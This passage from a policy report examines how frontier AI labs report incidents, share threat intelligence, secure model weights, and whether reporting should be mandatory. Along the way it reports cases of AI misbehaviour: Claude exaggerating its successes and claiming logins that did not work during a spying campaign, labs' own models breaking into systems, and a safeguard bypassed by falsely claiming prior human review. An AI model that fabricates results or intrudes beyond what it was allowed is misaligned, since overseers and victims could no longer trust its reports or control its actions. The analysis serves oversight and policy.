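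Officials met the Accord's signatories on 3 December. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The target for each company to have an independent board committee reviewing compliance is also 31 January. The published milestones set no deadline for reporting an incident. Nothing public by early December showed that the Force had penalised anyone under its October demand.

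### Inquiries after the event

Regulators that didn't receive a timely notice can still ask for information later, and some of them can compel an answer.

The FTC's investigation covers OpenAI and other developers, and reports on 30 September suggested it was about to escalate. The agency can issue civil investigative demands, which require a company to hand over documents, answer written questions or give testimony. A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand, but if it ignores one, the FTC can go to court to enforce it.

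California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September after the Hugging Face attack. Duball reports that Bonta then served an investigative subpoena for more details about the security of the company's models and the risks they pose. Bonta announced the subpoena on 1 October and sued OpenAI on 16 November. OpenAI had notified 100 organisations before both steps. The notices could help the company show it was dealing with the problem, but they also give investigators a list of people to interview.

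Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can request documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose models. The office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify what the company must supply and set a deadline. A company that refuses, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks the same fines as one that fails to report a serious incident. The office can also evaluate a model itself, though a lab might again dispute whether the Act covers a research model it never released.

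An inquiry can obtain much more than a first notice, including internal messages, logs and testimony from the staff who saw the early alerts. It also depends less on a lab's goodwill than a voluntary review does. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Duball cites. One of the employees said they had been the contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face review. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, lab staff may now be more careful about what they volunteer, whereas a subpoena gives them a legal reason to answer.

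The disadvantage is the delay. OpenAI staff saw the first warning signs in late May, and California opened its investigation in September. By then a lab may have deleted logs as a matter of routine, so as soon as an inquiry looks likely, its lawyers should order staff to preserve the logs.

An open inquiry also makes it riskier to stay silent about the next incident. In 2016 hackers stole data on millions of Uber's users and drivers while the FTC was already investigating an earlier breach. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, hid the new breach from the agency, and in 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a crime. With inquiries open in Washington and California, a lab that finds another stray agent in its logs needs to check whether it should add the incident to an answer it has already given.

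## Sharing threat intelligence with governments and other labs

Subpoenas and inquiries uncover facts about harm that has already happened, but a lab holds information that could prevent an attack on somebody else if it reaches the right people in time. Nearly all sharing of this information is voluntary, and outsiders see little of it.

### What a lab knows that others don't

| What the lab knows | Who can act on it | How long it stays useful |
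|---|---|---|
| Attempts on its own systems, such as network addresses, stolen logins and fake job applicants | Other labs, shared suppliers, cloud providers, police | Addresses: hours or days. Methods: months or longer |
| Misuse of its models by hackers and states | The intended victims, other labs the same customer might turn to, intelligence agencies and police | A warning to a victim: hours. Methods: months |
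| Flaws its models find in other people's software | The software's maker, then everyone who runs it | Until users install a fix, which can take years |

Security teams often use the "pyramid of pain", which security specialist David Bianco drew up in 2013, to explain roughly how long clues about an attacker stay useful. It ranks clues by how much trouble they cause attackers once defenders know them. An attacker can switch to a new network address in minutes, but has to retrain people to change the way they work. AI agents probably make the easily changed clues at the bottom of the pyramid go stale even faster, since an agent can rewrite its tools with little effort. An address the attacker has stopped using still has some value, because other organisations can search their old logs for it.

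Only a lab is likely to know how its models are being misused. A bank under attack sees strange traffic, but the lab may be able to read the attacker's instructions to the model and find a list of the next targets.

A lab should handle software flaws differently from other threat intelligence, because sharing the details widely helps attackers until a fix exists. It should tell the software's maker first and keep the details from almost everyone else.

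### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The best-known channel between labs is the agreement that all the Forum's members signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* restricts sharing to those members, so xAI and the Chinese labs are outside it. It covers three categories of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
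- threats, meaning attempts to get into or manipulate the models, with details of suspected attackers and the traces they leave
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with weapons or hacking, or an ability to act autonomously

These categories fit an outside attack better than a lab's own accident. The badly configured test environments behind Anthropic's break-ins, for example, aren't obviously a weakness in a model or a threat to one, although a generous reading of the first category might include them. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic used the Forum to warn the other labs that hired the same contractor. OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own logs, so the clearest known case of one lab's disclosure leading another to act didn't depend on a confidential channel.

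The Frontier Model Forum also lists nine permitted uses, all connected with safety or security. A member that learns of a jailbreak can test its own models against it, create synthetic training examples to fix the weakness, or improve its monitoring. It can't use the information just to build a better product. Without that rule, a lab would have good reason to keep quiet about a dangerous new capability, since describing it might help a competitor's research. But the rule is probably hard to enforce, because a researcher can't forget what a rival's report contained.

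The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported the first-year results in February 2026. Members had exchanged details of security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks, and safety protocols. They had also used shared material to develop guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful biological and cyber work. The Forum claimed concrete improvements at member firms but gave no counts or cases, and it didn't say how long members took to share what they found. Outsiders can't tell whether all six firms contribute or one supplies most of the material. The Forum could publish the number of items shared, the typical delay, and the proportion that led a recipient to change something, without revealing anything an attacker could use.

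It plans to try sharing threat intelligence with other frontier companies. In May 2026, more than a year after the signing, it was still exploring how to share with governments.

### Public reports and private briefings

Labs also publish reports on how people have misused their models. OpenAI and Microsoft described five state-linked groups in February 2024, and Anthropic and Google have since published similar reports. These reports reach companies outside the Forum, but they also reach attackers, so a lab usually closes the attackers' accounts before publishing and leaves out some details. The Forum has sometimes helped share such details among its members, for example by alerting researchers at other firms to lessons from OpenAI's threat reports and to jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

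A private briefing can be faster and more specific. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, released a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and other governments (CISA, 2025). CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) recommends submitting an encrypted web form and emailing a representative of the partnership. The playbook also explains what CISA will do with a report, which is useful when a lab's staff have to persuade its lawyers to let them send one.

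CISA may have less capacity to respond than it did then. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, said the agency was sending out fewer alerts because of funding and staff cuts, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). CISA is also not part of the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that without CISA, the Force could have trouble working with operators of critical infrastructure.

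### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's report of 13 November 2025 on a spying campaign run largely by AI shows how a lab can share information with the people who need it.

| Date in 2025 | What Anthropic did | Who received information |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | Detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool | No outsider, as far as is known |
| The next ten days | Traced the operation and closed accounts as it identified them | Affected organisations, "as appropriate", and the authorities |
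| 13 November | Published its findings | Everyone, including the attackers |

Anthropic said with high confidence that the attackers were a group sponsored by the Chinese state. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in to make a few important decisions. Claude also exaggerated its successes and sometimes claimed to have obtained logins that didn't work.

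The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont and other specialists complained that the report had no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as network addresses and file fingerprints. Critics also wanted evidence for the link to China, and some doubted that the AI had been as independent as Anthropic claimed. The attackers had relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, so Beaumont thought existing defences would probably detect them.

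Anthropic had reasons not to publish the indicators. The authorities and the victims may have received them privately, and publishing them would have shown the attackers which of their traces Anthropic had noticed. After about two months, most of the addresses were probably useless for blocking an attack, but a company that Anthropic didn't know about could still have searched its September logs for them. Anthropic could have published the indicators the attackers had already abandoned and given the rest to CISA and the other labs.

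The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent is harder to verify, because only Anthropic had the conversations it was based on. An outside reviewer could have checked it against the logs, much as METR and Redwood Research later examined OpenAI's. For the victims, the September warnings mattered far more than the November report, but the public knows almost nothing about how soon each victim was warned, what Anthropic told them, or whether the warnings stopped anything.

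### A sharing centre that hasn't opened

Many American industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, where companies pool warnings about attacks. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for one for AI security, the AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan assigned the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's cyber director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a senior CISA official called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and didn't know when it would be finished. There has been no sign of a launch since. A separate organisation has used the same name since October 2025, when it announced its own launch in *Artificial Intelligence Information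 Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), so a lab should check which of the two it is dealing with.

The government may not need a new centre for sharing AI threat information. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's own centre, IT-ISAC, argues for using the existing information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). These already have members, staff and secure systems, and an attack on a lab's email server is much like an attack on anyone else's. They are less familiar with jailbreaks and stolen model weights, and most of the expertise on those is in the labs.

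The US government has moved faster on software flaws. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, it created a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle for flaws that AI finds. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported in July that the government would bring AI developers and providers of essential services together to share such findings. Gold Eagle checks reports and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify then go to VINCE, the platform CISA already uses to coordinate disclosure with software makers, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

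This should help a software maker that would otherwise get the same report from several labs' models. But Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* cautions companies to consider how the scheme will handle liability and confidentiality. A central store of unfixed flaws would also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, so a lab might reasonably ask how the government protects that store.

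### What the testing agreements carry

CAISI has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some on models with reduced safeguards. In earlier work with Anthropic, government testers found that someone could bypass a model's safeguards by claiming a human had already reviewed a request, and Anthropic fixed the weakness.

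CAISI says the testing agreements are meant to support "information-sharing", according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. In context, this seems to mean information about what models can do and how to improve them. The public descriptions include no requirement that a lab tell CAISI when someone has entered its network or copied its weights. The voluntary federal guidance on control incidents involves NIST, which houses CAISI, but it is separate from the testing agreements.

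The UK's AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary access. The British government's July 2025 agreement with OpenAI provides for sharing technical information about capabilities and security risks, but again includes no duty to report breaches. The institute can still learn of incidents from its own tests, as it did with Mythos 5.

These contacts would be useful in an emergency because the lab and the testers already know each other and have secure ways to exchange files. But if a lab's weights are stolen, telling the testers may not alert the FBI or CISA. The labs and both governments could fix this by naming a contact for breaches and stating which other agencies will see what the lab reports.

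### Antitrust and liability

Companies may worry that exchanging confidential information with competitors will violate antitrust law, or that sharing a customer's data will get them sued. According to Lawfare, before 2015 company lawyers in almost every industry advised against sharing for these reasons, and the fear held companies back even where the actual risk was small.

Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is often confused with the agency CISA because they have the same initials. The Act protects companies from liability when they share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other or the federal government in the way it prescribes, and it exempts that sharing from antitrust law. It also covers some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules, as CNA notes.

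The Act's protection has become unreliable because Congress keeps renewing it for short periods. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November (McDonald Hopkins, *The uncertain future of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*). That extension ran out on 30 January 2026, and a new one followed on 3 February. A funding bill in September moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

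The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035, but the Senate's version wouldn't. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long extension to include limits on government pressure over online speech (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to adopt the House's text. In late November there was still no sign of a renewal.

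Daniel told Roll Call that the uncertainty had not changed existing sharing very much, though it may have discouraged organisations from starting. That matters for AI companies because many of them are new to sharing threat intelligence. A lab can reduce the risk now by signing contracts that set out what each party may do with shared information, as the Forum's members have done. Those contracts would still provide some protection after a lapse.

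Even if Congress renews the Act, it may not cover everything labs want to share. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI. An intruder's network address clearly counts as an indicator. A jailbreak might count, but a finding that a model can help design a pathogen almost certainly doesn't. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but he would add distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy of a model on the original's answers. The House bill would add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

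The Department of Homeland Security has replaced an advisory council where companies discussed threats with officials. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the new council, ANCHOR-CI, lacks the old one's liability protections.

### Customers' data and the government's secrets

A lab's evidence of misuse consists largely of its customers' conversations, which may contain the names, passwords and files of the people under attack. The 2015 Act requires companies to remove personal information before they share threat intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service, recent inspector general reviews found no violations of that rule. But those reviews concern ordinary threat indicators, and it is much easier to remove personal information from these than from a long chat.

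A lab can usually describe the method and list the attacker's addresses without sharing the attacker's conversation with the model. A victim also needs to know which of its accounts the attacker used, but other labs don't. If the police want the full conversation, the lab can preserve it and ask for a warrant or court order, unless someone's life may depend on a quick answer.

A government agency may not tell a lab who attacked it if the information came from an informant or an intercepted message, because sharing it could expose the source. When the lab sends in a report and hears nothing back, its staff have little reason to send another.

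The usual remedy is for the agency to share the warning without its source, for example by telling the lab to look for a particular address without explaining how it learned of the address. Under the 2015 Act, agencies must have procedures for sharing both classified and unclassified information, and the government's automated system can distribute an unclassified indicator that came from a secret operation. Labs can also get security clearances for a few employees so that they can hear the rest. That works less well if those employees aren't allowed to tell the engineers what to fix, so the agency should agree with them beforehand on what they can pass on.

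### Will regulators use it?

The 2015 Act restricts federal, state and local authorities from using shared indicators for regulation or enforcement, and exempts the indicators from public-records requests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). A regulator can still subpoena the internal logs of a company that shares indicators. That limit on the protection seems right, since a lab could otherwise shield any embarrassing fact from investigators by sharing it first.

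The Frontier Model Forum worries that sharing threat intelligence could trigger a duty to report. In Illinois, for example, the reporting deadline will start when a lab reasonably believes an incident has occurred. A lab that has warned its competitors about an incident will struggle to argue that it didn't hold that belief when it warned them.

A lab's warning to other companies would only be evidence of what the lab already knew, and any duty to report the incident would exist without it. If lawyers have to approve every network address before the lab shares it, the address will probably be out of date by the time anyone receives it. Labs can mostly fix this through procedure, by having the security team send the urgent technical details while the lawyers check the reporting deadlines. Legislators could help by stating that a warning to other companies isn't an admission that an incident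 is reportable.

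## What is known about current practice at each lab

Outsiders know far more about how labs test their models than about how labs test their own defences. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine AI companies, OpenAI disclosed which organisations had tested GPT-5.5, that the longest test lasted two to three weeks, and that no payment depended on the results. No lab seems to have published similar details about a simulated attack on its training infrastructure. The evidence on security comes from the labs' own statements, their survey answers, a few outside reviews and publicly known breaches.

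### How far to trust the evidence

The labs' written policies contain the most detail. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework of February 2026 describes how staff should identify an event, call in an "AI Incident Commander", assemble a team of specialists and report to the authorities by the legal deadline. California law forbids large developers to make materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks, which gives readers some reason to believe such a document. But the procedure starts only when someone notices an event, and Anthropic took months to notice break-ins by its own models.

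A lab's account of an incident tends to be more reliable about what happened than about why. Anthropic later added only one break-in to its first list of break-ins, but it withdrew much of its explanation. An accurate account can also be incomplete. OpenAI first described the Hugging Face attack without mentioning the warnings its staff had seen in May and June.

Survey answers also don't show how staff will use their judgment. In spring 2026, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its plans for AI safety incidents included escalation thresholds and on-call rotations. That may well have been true, but when its on-call staff traced suspicious activity to an evaluation in late June, they let the evaluation continue.

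Outside reviewers can check a company's claims if they get access to its records. The report by METR and Redwood Research is therefore the best public evidence of how OpenAI's agents behaved. It is much weaker evidence about the company's management because it covered only one week.

Breaches that a lab confirms are the hardest evidence to dispute, but they are a poor basis for comparing labs. OpenAI and Anthropic have long public records of security failures partly because they publish more, and because journalists and security researchers watch them more closely. Alibaba's shorter record could mean that its systems are more secure, that nobody has looked for failures, or that nobody has disclosed them.

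### What the index measured

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, published in July, its staff used public documents and a 35-question survey, sent out on 20 April, to collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the survey. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and xAI did not, and it was the first time xAI had not replied. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best.

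The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's discovery of break-ins by its own models, and the intrusions by Hacktron and Cathedral.

The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. These grades are not security ratings, and the institute acknowledges that it could not assess how much labs invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It also had to assume that official reports were truthful. Incident reporting was one of ten indicators in a category on information sharing. Because the other indicators included whether a company had answered the institute's own survey and endorsed its statement against building superintelligence, a good grade in that category is weak evidence of whether the company would report a breach.

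The survey didn't cover infrastructure security either. Sixteen questions were about whistleblowing, and most of the others were about testing and managing models. OpenAI used a free-text box at the end to describe its bug bounty, its policy for outsiders who report flaws, and its grants for security research.

### OpenAI's "no policy" answer

In its survey, the institute asked whether each company had a formal, written policy requiring it to notify external authorities when testing showed that a model exceeded the company's own "unacceptable-risk" threshold, even if the company would never release the model. OpenAI chose "No policy – there is no written requirement to notify any external body."

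OpenAI gave that answer to a question about dangerous test results, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if someone stole its weights. The Future of Life Institute left out the question when it reproduced the answer in its comparison of incident reporting, so OpenAI appears there to have had no written policy on notifying anyone about anything. OpenAI also had reporting duties under the EU's Code of Practice and California law, regardless of its own policy.

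The institute asked whether OpenAI had a written policy requiring it to warn a government if it found an unreleased model too dangerous under its own rules. OpenAI had none, which is worrying, and the institute recommended that it adopt one. OpenAI did warn publicly about Astra in August, but it could have chosen not to.

Google DeepMind said it "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities, when doing so would help, if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. That leaves Google to decide whether the risk is material and whether sharing would help. Another company said its policy required prompt notice to a regulator.

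### Are the labs ready for an emergency?

The survey also asked which of five emergency measures each company had in place:

- returning a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, with a successful test in the past year
- quickly tightening a model's safeguards worldwide, also with a test in the past year
- at least one full live drill in the past year
- a written plan with a threshold for starting the response, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster
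- a 24-hour communication protocol and contacts at the relevant government agencies

Z.ai ticked all five items. OpenAI answered in its own words, saying it could roll back models rapidly and had done so in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. It also described formal response plans but didn't mention a full drill in the past year or a 24-hour line to government. Anthropic referred the institute to its published policies.

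Z.ai's answer appears to be the strongest, but nobody outside the company has checked it. The institute also reports that Z.ai had commissioned no outside safety testing before release. The first two measures wouldn't affect a stolen copy, but the drill, the duty roster and the government contacts would help after a break-in.

Since the survey, OpenAI has notified many outside organisations about its models' behaviour and tightened its rules for handling alerts. It is not publicly clear whether a written policy now requires OpenAI to send such notices, or to tell a government about a model that exceeds its risk threshold.

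### Lab by lab

The table combines the index's evidence with what became public later. "Not disclosed" means there is no known public statement either way. "None found" means the institute looked for a public programme or document and didn't find one. Only a company's own statement counts as evidence that it doesn't do something. The table can't include test summaries that labs may show to customers under confidentiality agreements.

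| Lab | Infrastructure tests by outsiders | Results published | Bug bounty covering infrastructure | Written policy on notifying authorities | Threat reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Planned tests: not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes, through HackerOne | Yes, in its compliance framework; signed the EU Code | Yes, at least three in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Yes; it announced simulated attacks by the firm SpecterOps in 2025 | Not disclosed | Yes, through Bugcrowd | Says it had none for models over its own risk threshold; signed the EU Code | Yes, nine from February 2024 to February 2026 |
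| Google DeepMind | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes for AI products and Google Cloud; training systems unclear | "Aims" to share information on models that endanger the public; signed the EU Code | Yes, from January 2025 |
| Meta | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Privacy and security flaws in Meta AI; training systems unclear | Gives authorities summaries of internal-use risks "as appropriate"; declined the EU Code | None found for its AI models |
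| xAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes, explicitly | No company policy found; signed the EU Code's safety chapter | None found |
| Mistral | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None found | No company policy found; signed the EU Code | None found |
| DeepSeek | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None found | No company policy found; Chinese law requires some reports | None found |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None found | No company policy found; Chinese law requires some reports | None found |
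| Z.ai | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None found | Told the institute it has a 24-hour protocol with agencies; Chinese law requires some reports | None found |

The results column has the fewest entries, and the need for secrecy explains only part of that. A lab can't publish a working method of reaching its model weights, and it might reasonably withhold its detection time because that would tell attackers how long they have before they are noticed. But it could still publish the date of its last security exercise, how long it lasted, who ran it, and whether it covered suppliers. Labs already publish that kind of information about tests of their models.

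In its index, the Future of Life Institute looked mainly for bounty programmes that reward finding bad model behaviour, such as jailbreaks. xAI's bounty excludes those but explicitly covers logins, exposed data and infrastructure, with typical rewards of $7,500 to $20,000 for the most serious flaws. xAI therefore has one of the clearest commitments to pay for infrastructure flaws, although it failed the index overall. Because of its focus on model behaviour, the institute may also have missed ordinary security bounties at the Chinese labs. In its summary, the institute credits Meta with bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but its detailed evidence describes a programme limited to privacy and security.

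The institute lists the threat reports as "public incident notification", but they are mostly about customers who misused a lab's models. OpenAI's nine reports show that it investigates hackers and propagandists who use ChatGPT. They are weak evidence that it would tell the public about an intruder in its own network. OpenAI did not tell the public when it had an intruder in 2023.

A search for company policies can miss commitments made elsewhere. The institute found nothing from Mistral on notifying governments, but Mistral had promised, by signing the EU Code, to report serious incidents, including the theft of weights, to the European AI Office. The Chinese laws that the institute cites are narrower and mostly concern unlawful content and users' misuse of AI services, although China's separate rules on network incidents would cover some break-ins.

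### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos

The most serious known case of outsiders using a restricted model began in April 2026. Anthropic had judged its model Mythos too dangerous for general release and announced that it was offering it to a limited group of testers. A handful of people in a private Discord chat got access the same day, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2026).

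One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and had access through that job. Information from an earlier theft at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models, also helped the group reach Claude Mythos. The intruders at Mercor had got in through a weakness in LiteLLM, a third-party open-source tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

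The members went on using Mythos regularly, though not for cybersecurity work, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access is well supported, but the claim that the use was harmless comes only from that person. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Anthropic's wording suggests that it may have learned of the access from journalists.

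According to VKTR, Anthropic had not confirmed at the time how the group got in, whether the company had cut off their access, or whether they had used the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the outcome of the investigation since. The three unconfirmed details are the main facts for a director or regulator, along with when Anthropic's own monitoring first noticed the group, if it ever did.

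There is no evidence that anyone copied the weights. The group could use Mythos only while it ran on computers that Anthropic or its vendor could shut down, so the danger was much smaller than if the weights had been stolen. But a state-backed group with the same access might have used those days to look for flaws in other people's software, which doesn't require a copy of the weights.

Meta, another of Mercor's customers, paused its contracts after the breach, though pausing work with a supplier can't recover data already lost. Several groups of people whose personal information had leaked sued Mercor.

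### Other intrusions and exposed data

Three Hacktron researchers, who work in India according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, broke into OpenAI in July 2026. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that they took less than 72 hours, spent under $3,000 on AI and received a $6,500 reward from OpenAI. That is within the time and budget RAND allows for the attackers that SL2 should stop, although RAND assumes one specialist rather than three. The case shows that three people with a small budget could reach code a competitor would want. OpenAI says the code repository they reached held no weights, so the case doesn't show that the security of its weights was below SL2.

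Infobae argues that every lab operates as two companies, a highly secure one that builds the model and another that pays salaries, sells licences and chats on Slack, using the same tools as any ordinary business. It says the intruders all came in through the second. This fits Cathedral and the hidden recorder at OpenAI, and fits Hacktron fairly well. But Infobae also claims that the three incidents "bounced off" the secure part, and there is no evidence that anyone in these cases tried to get into it. Some valuable material was also kept outside the secure part, including OpenAI's code and Anthropic's messages about new models.

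Several older cases involved suppliers or simple mistakes:

| Lab | What happened | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In November 2025 an intruder at Mixpanel, an analytics company, took names, email addresses and rough locations of some of OpenAI's business users | Mixpanel noticed on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November; OpenAI told the public the next day |
| xAI | In 2025 an employee left a key to private models, some of them apparently made for SpaceX and Tesla, in a public code repository | A security firm warned the employee in early March; the key still worked at the end of April |
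| DeepSeek | In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a database open to the internet, with over a million log entries that included chats and secret keys | DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it; how long it had been open is unclear |

The second and third of these did not require a skilled attacker. The xAI case is the most troubling, because someone had told an employee about the problem and it went unfixed for about two months. OpenAI acted quickly once it had Mixpanel's data, but had to wait 16 days to receive it. Fast action by a lab helps little if its contracts let suppliers take that long to share data.

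### Why "no known theft" proves little

At the end of 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights, and none seems to have come to light since. The less likely the public would be to hear of a theft, the weaker this is as evidence that the labs' defences work.

Suppose that, before considering the lack of reports, someone puts the chance that a theft has happened at p. Let d be the chance that the public would know about it by now. If there are no false reports, the chance of a theft given that nothing is public is:

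p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

In most cases d depends on whether the lab notices and whether the public then finds out. The table starts from a p of 20 per cent, which is only an example.

| Chance the lab notices | Chance the public then learns of it | Chance of a past theft, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 17% |
| 95% | 40% | 13% |
| 50% | 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 90% | 3.5% |

In the first row, the lack of publicly reported thefts hardly changes the probability that one has happened. It is strong evidence that none has happened only if labs are good at noticing thefts and the public usually hears about them, and there are reasons to doubt both.

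Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the lab has to notice the transfer or find traces of it later. Labs took weeks or months to notice several of the 2026 incidents involving their own models, even though those models made no consistent effort to hide and the labs had full logs. A foreign intelligence service would try much harder to stay hidden. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data should improve the odds of noticing a theft of weights, but Anthropic hasn't published a test of how well they work.

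A lab that discovers a breach may have little reason to tell the public. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach quiet for more than a year, and the reports that AI laws require go to authorities rather than the public. A government that learns of a theft may also want it kept secret while it investigates.

A thief who wants a ransom or attention will usually make the theft known. The leaks of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and an early Mistral model in 2024 became known because people posted the files online. A state that stole a model to use it would have strong reason to keep the theft secret. The silence is therefore fairly good evidence that no activist or extortionist has a leading lab's weights, but poor evidence about whether China or Russia does.

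None of this suggests that a theft has taken place. In every row of the table, the lack of any reported theft makes a past theft less likely than the starting estimate of 20 per cent. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device* reports that a researcher turned whistleblower suggested in 2026 that Chinese spies had infiltrated OpenAI and Anthropic, but that he offered no evidence. An outsider can't treat such a claim as a known breach just because a real breach might look the same to them.

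The same care applies to a lab's statement that it has "no indications" of stolen weights, as OpenAI said after it found the recorder. Such a statement would be reassuring if the lab's staff had checked every route by which the weights could leave, but much less so if they had looked only at one engineer's account. A lab could make these statements more convincing by publishing how often its defenders caught testers who tried to copy out a large dummy file. Without a figure like that, outsiders can't tell whether the lab has lost nothing or has missed a theft.

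## Should reporting be mandatory?

The dispute over mandatory reporting is about incidents that a lab knows about but might prefer to keep quiet, as OpenAI did after its 2023 breach. No law can make a lab report a theft it hasn't noticed. Labs already have some duties to report, but the American state laws on AI don't cover a theft of weights that injures nobody, and the Super Intelligence Force cited no statute when it demanded immediate disclosure in October. Legislators therefore have to decide whether to widen the duty, and how far.

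### The case for compulsion

Unless a lab reports the theft of a model, the government can't look for the stolen copy, warn hospitals and power companies about what the model can do, or start an investigation before anyone deletes the logs. Arnold and Llerena argue for a duty to report because companies know much more about the technology than governments do. They add that reports of real incidents could help settle political and factual disputes about AI, because both sides would be looking at the same events.

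A voluntary system also penalises candour, since companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't, as Arnold and Llerena point out. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) expect developers to withhold information unless they know that their competitors will run the same risks. A legal duty to report would give them that assurance, at least about competitors the law covers.

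The strongest argument for mandatory reporting is that other people bear much of the harm from a breach. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compares AI labs with chemical plants. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of such plants, and a company may spend too little on security if most of the damage from an attack would fall on its neighbours. The argument is even stronger for reporting than for prevention. A lab has its own reasons to prevent a theft, but once its model weights have been stolen, reporting the theft brings the lab mainly embarrassment and lawsuits, while the warning benefits others.

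Opponents can reply that labs will report serious incidents anyway to protect their reputations. OpenAI's notices to 100 outside organisations are some evidence for this, although the company may have sent many of them after California opened its investigation.

### Objections and replies

The Frontier Model Forum fears that a broad duty to report would bury the serious reports, and says companies would each interpret a vague duty differently. The tens of thousands of incidents under review in September give an idea of how many reports a broad duty might produce. If labs filed 30,000 reports a year and an official spent 20 minutes on each, reading them would take 10,000 hours, which is full-time work for about six people. A government could afford six readers, but they might still overlook the one serious case among thousands of similar forms.

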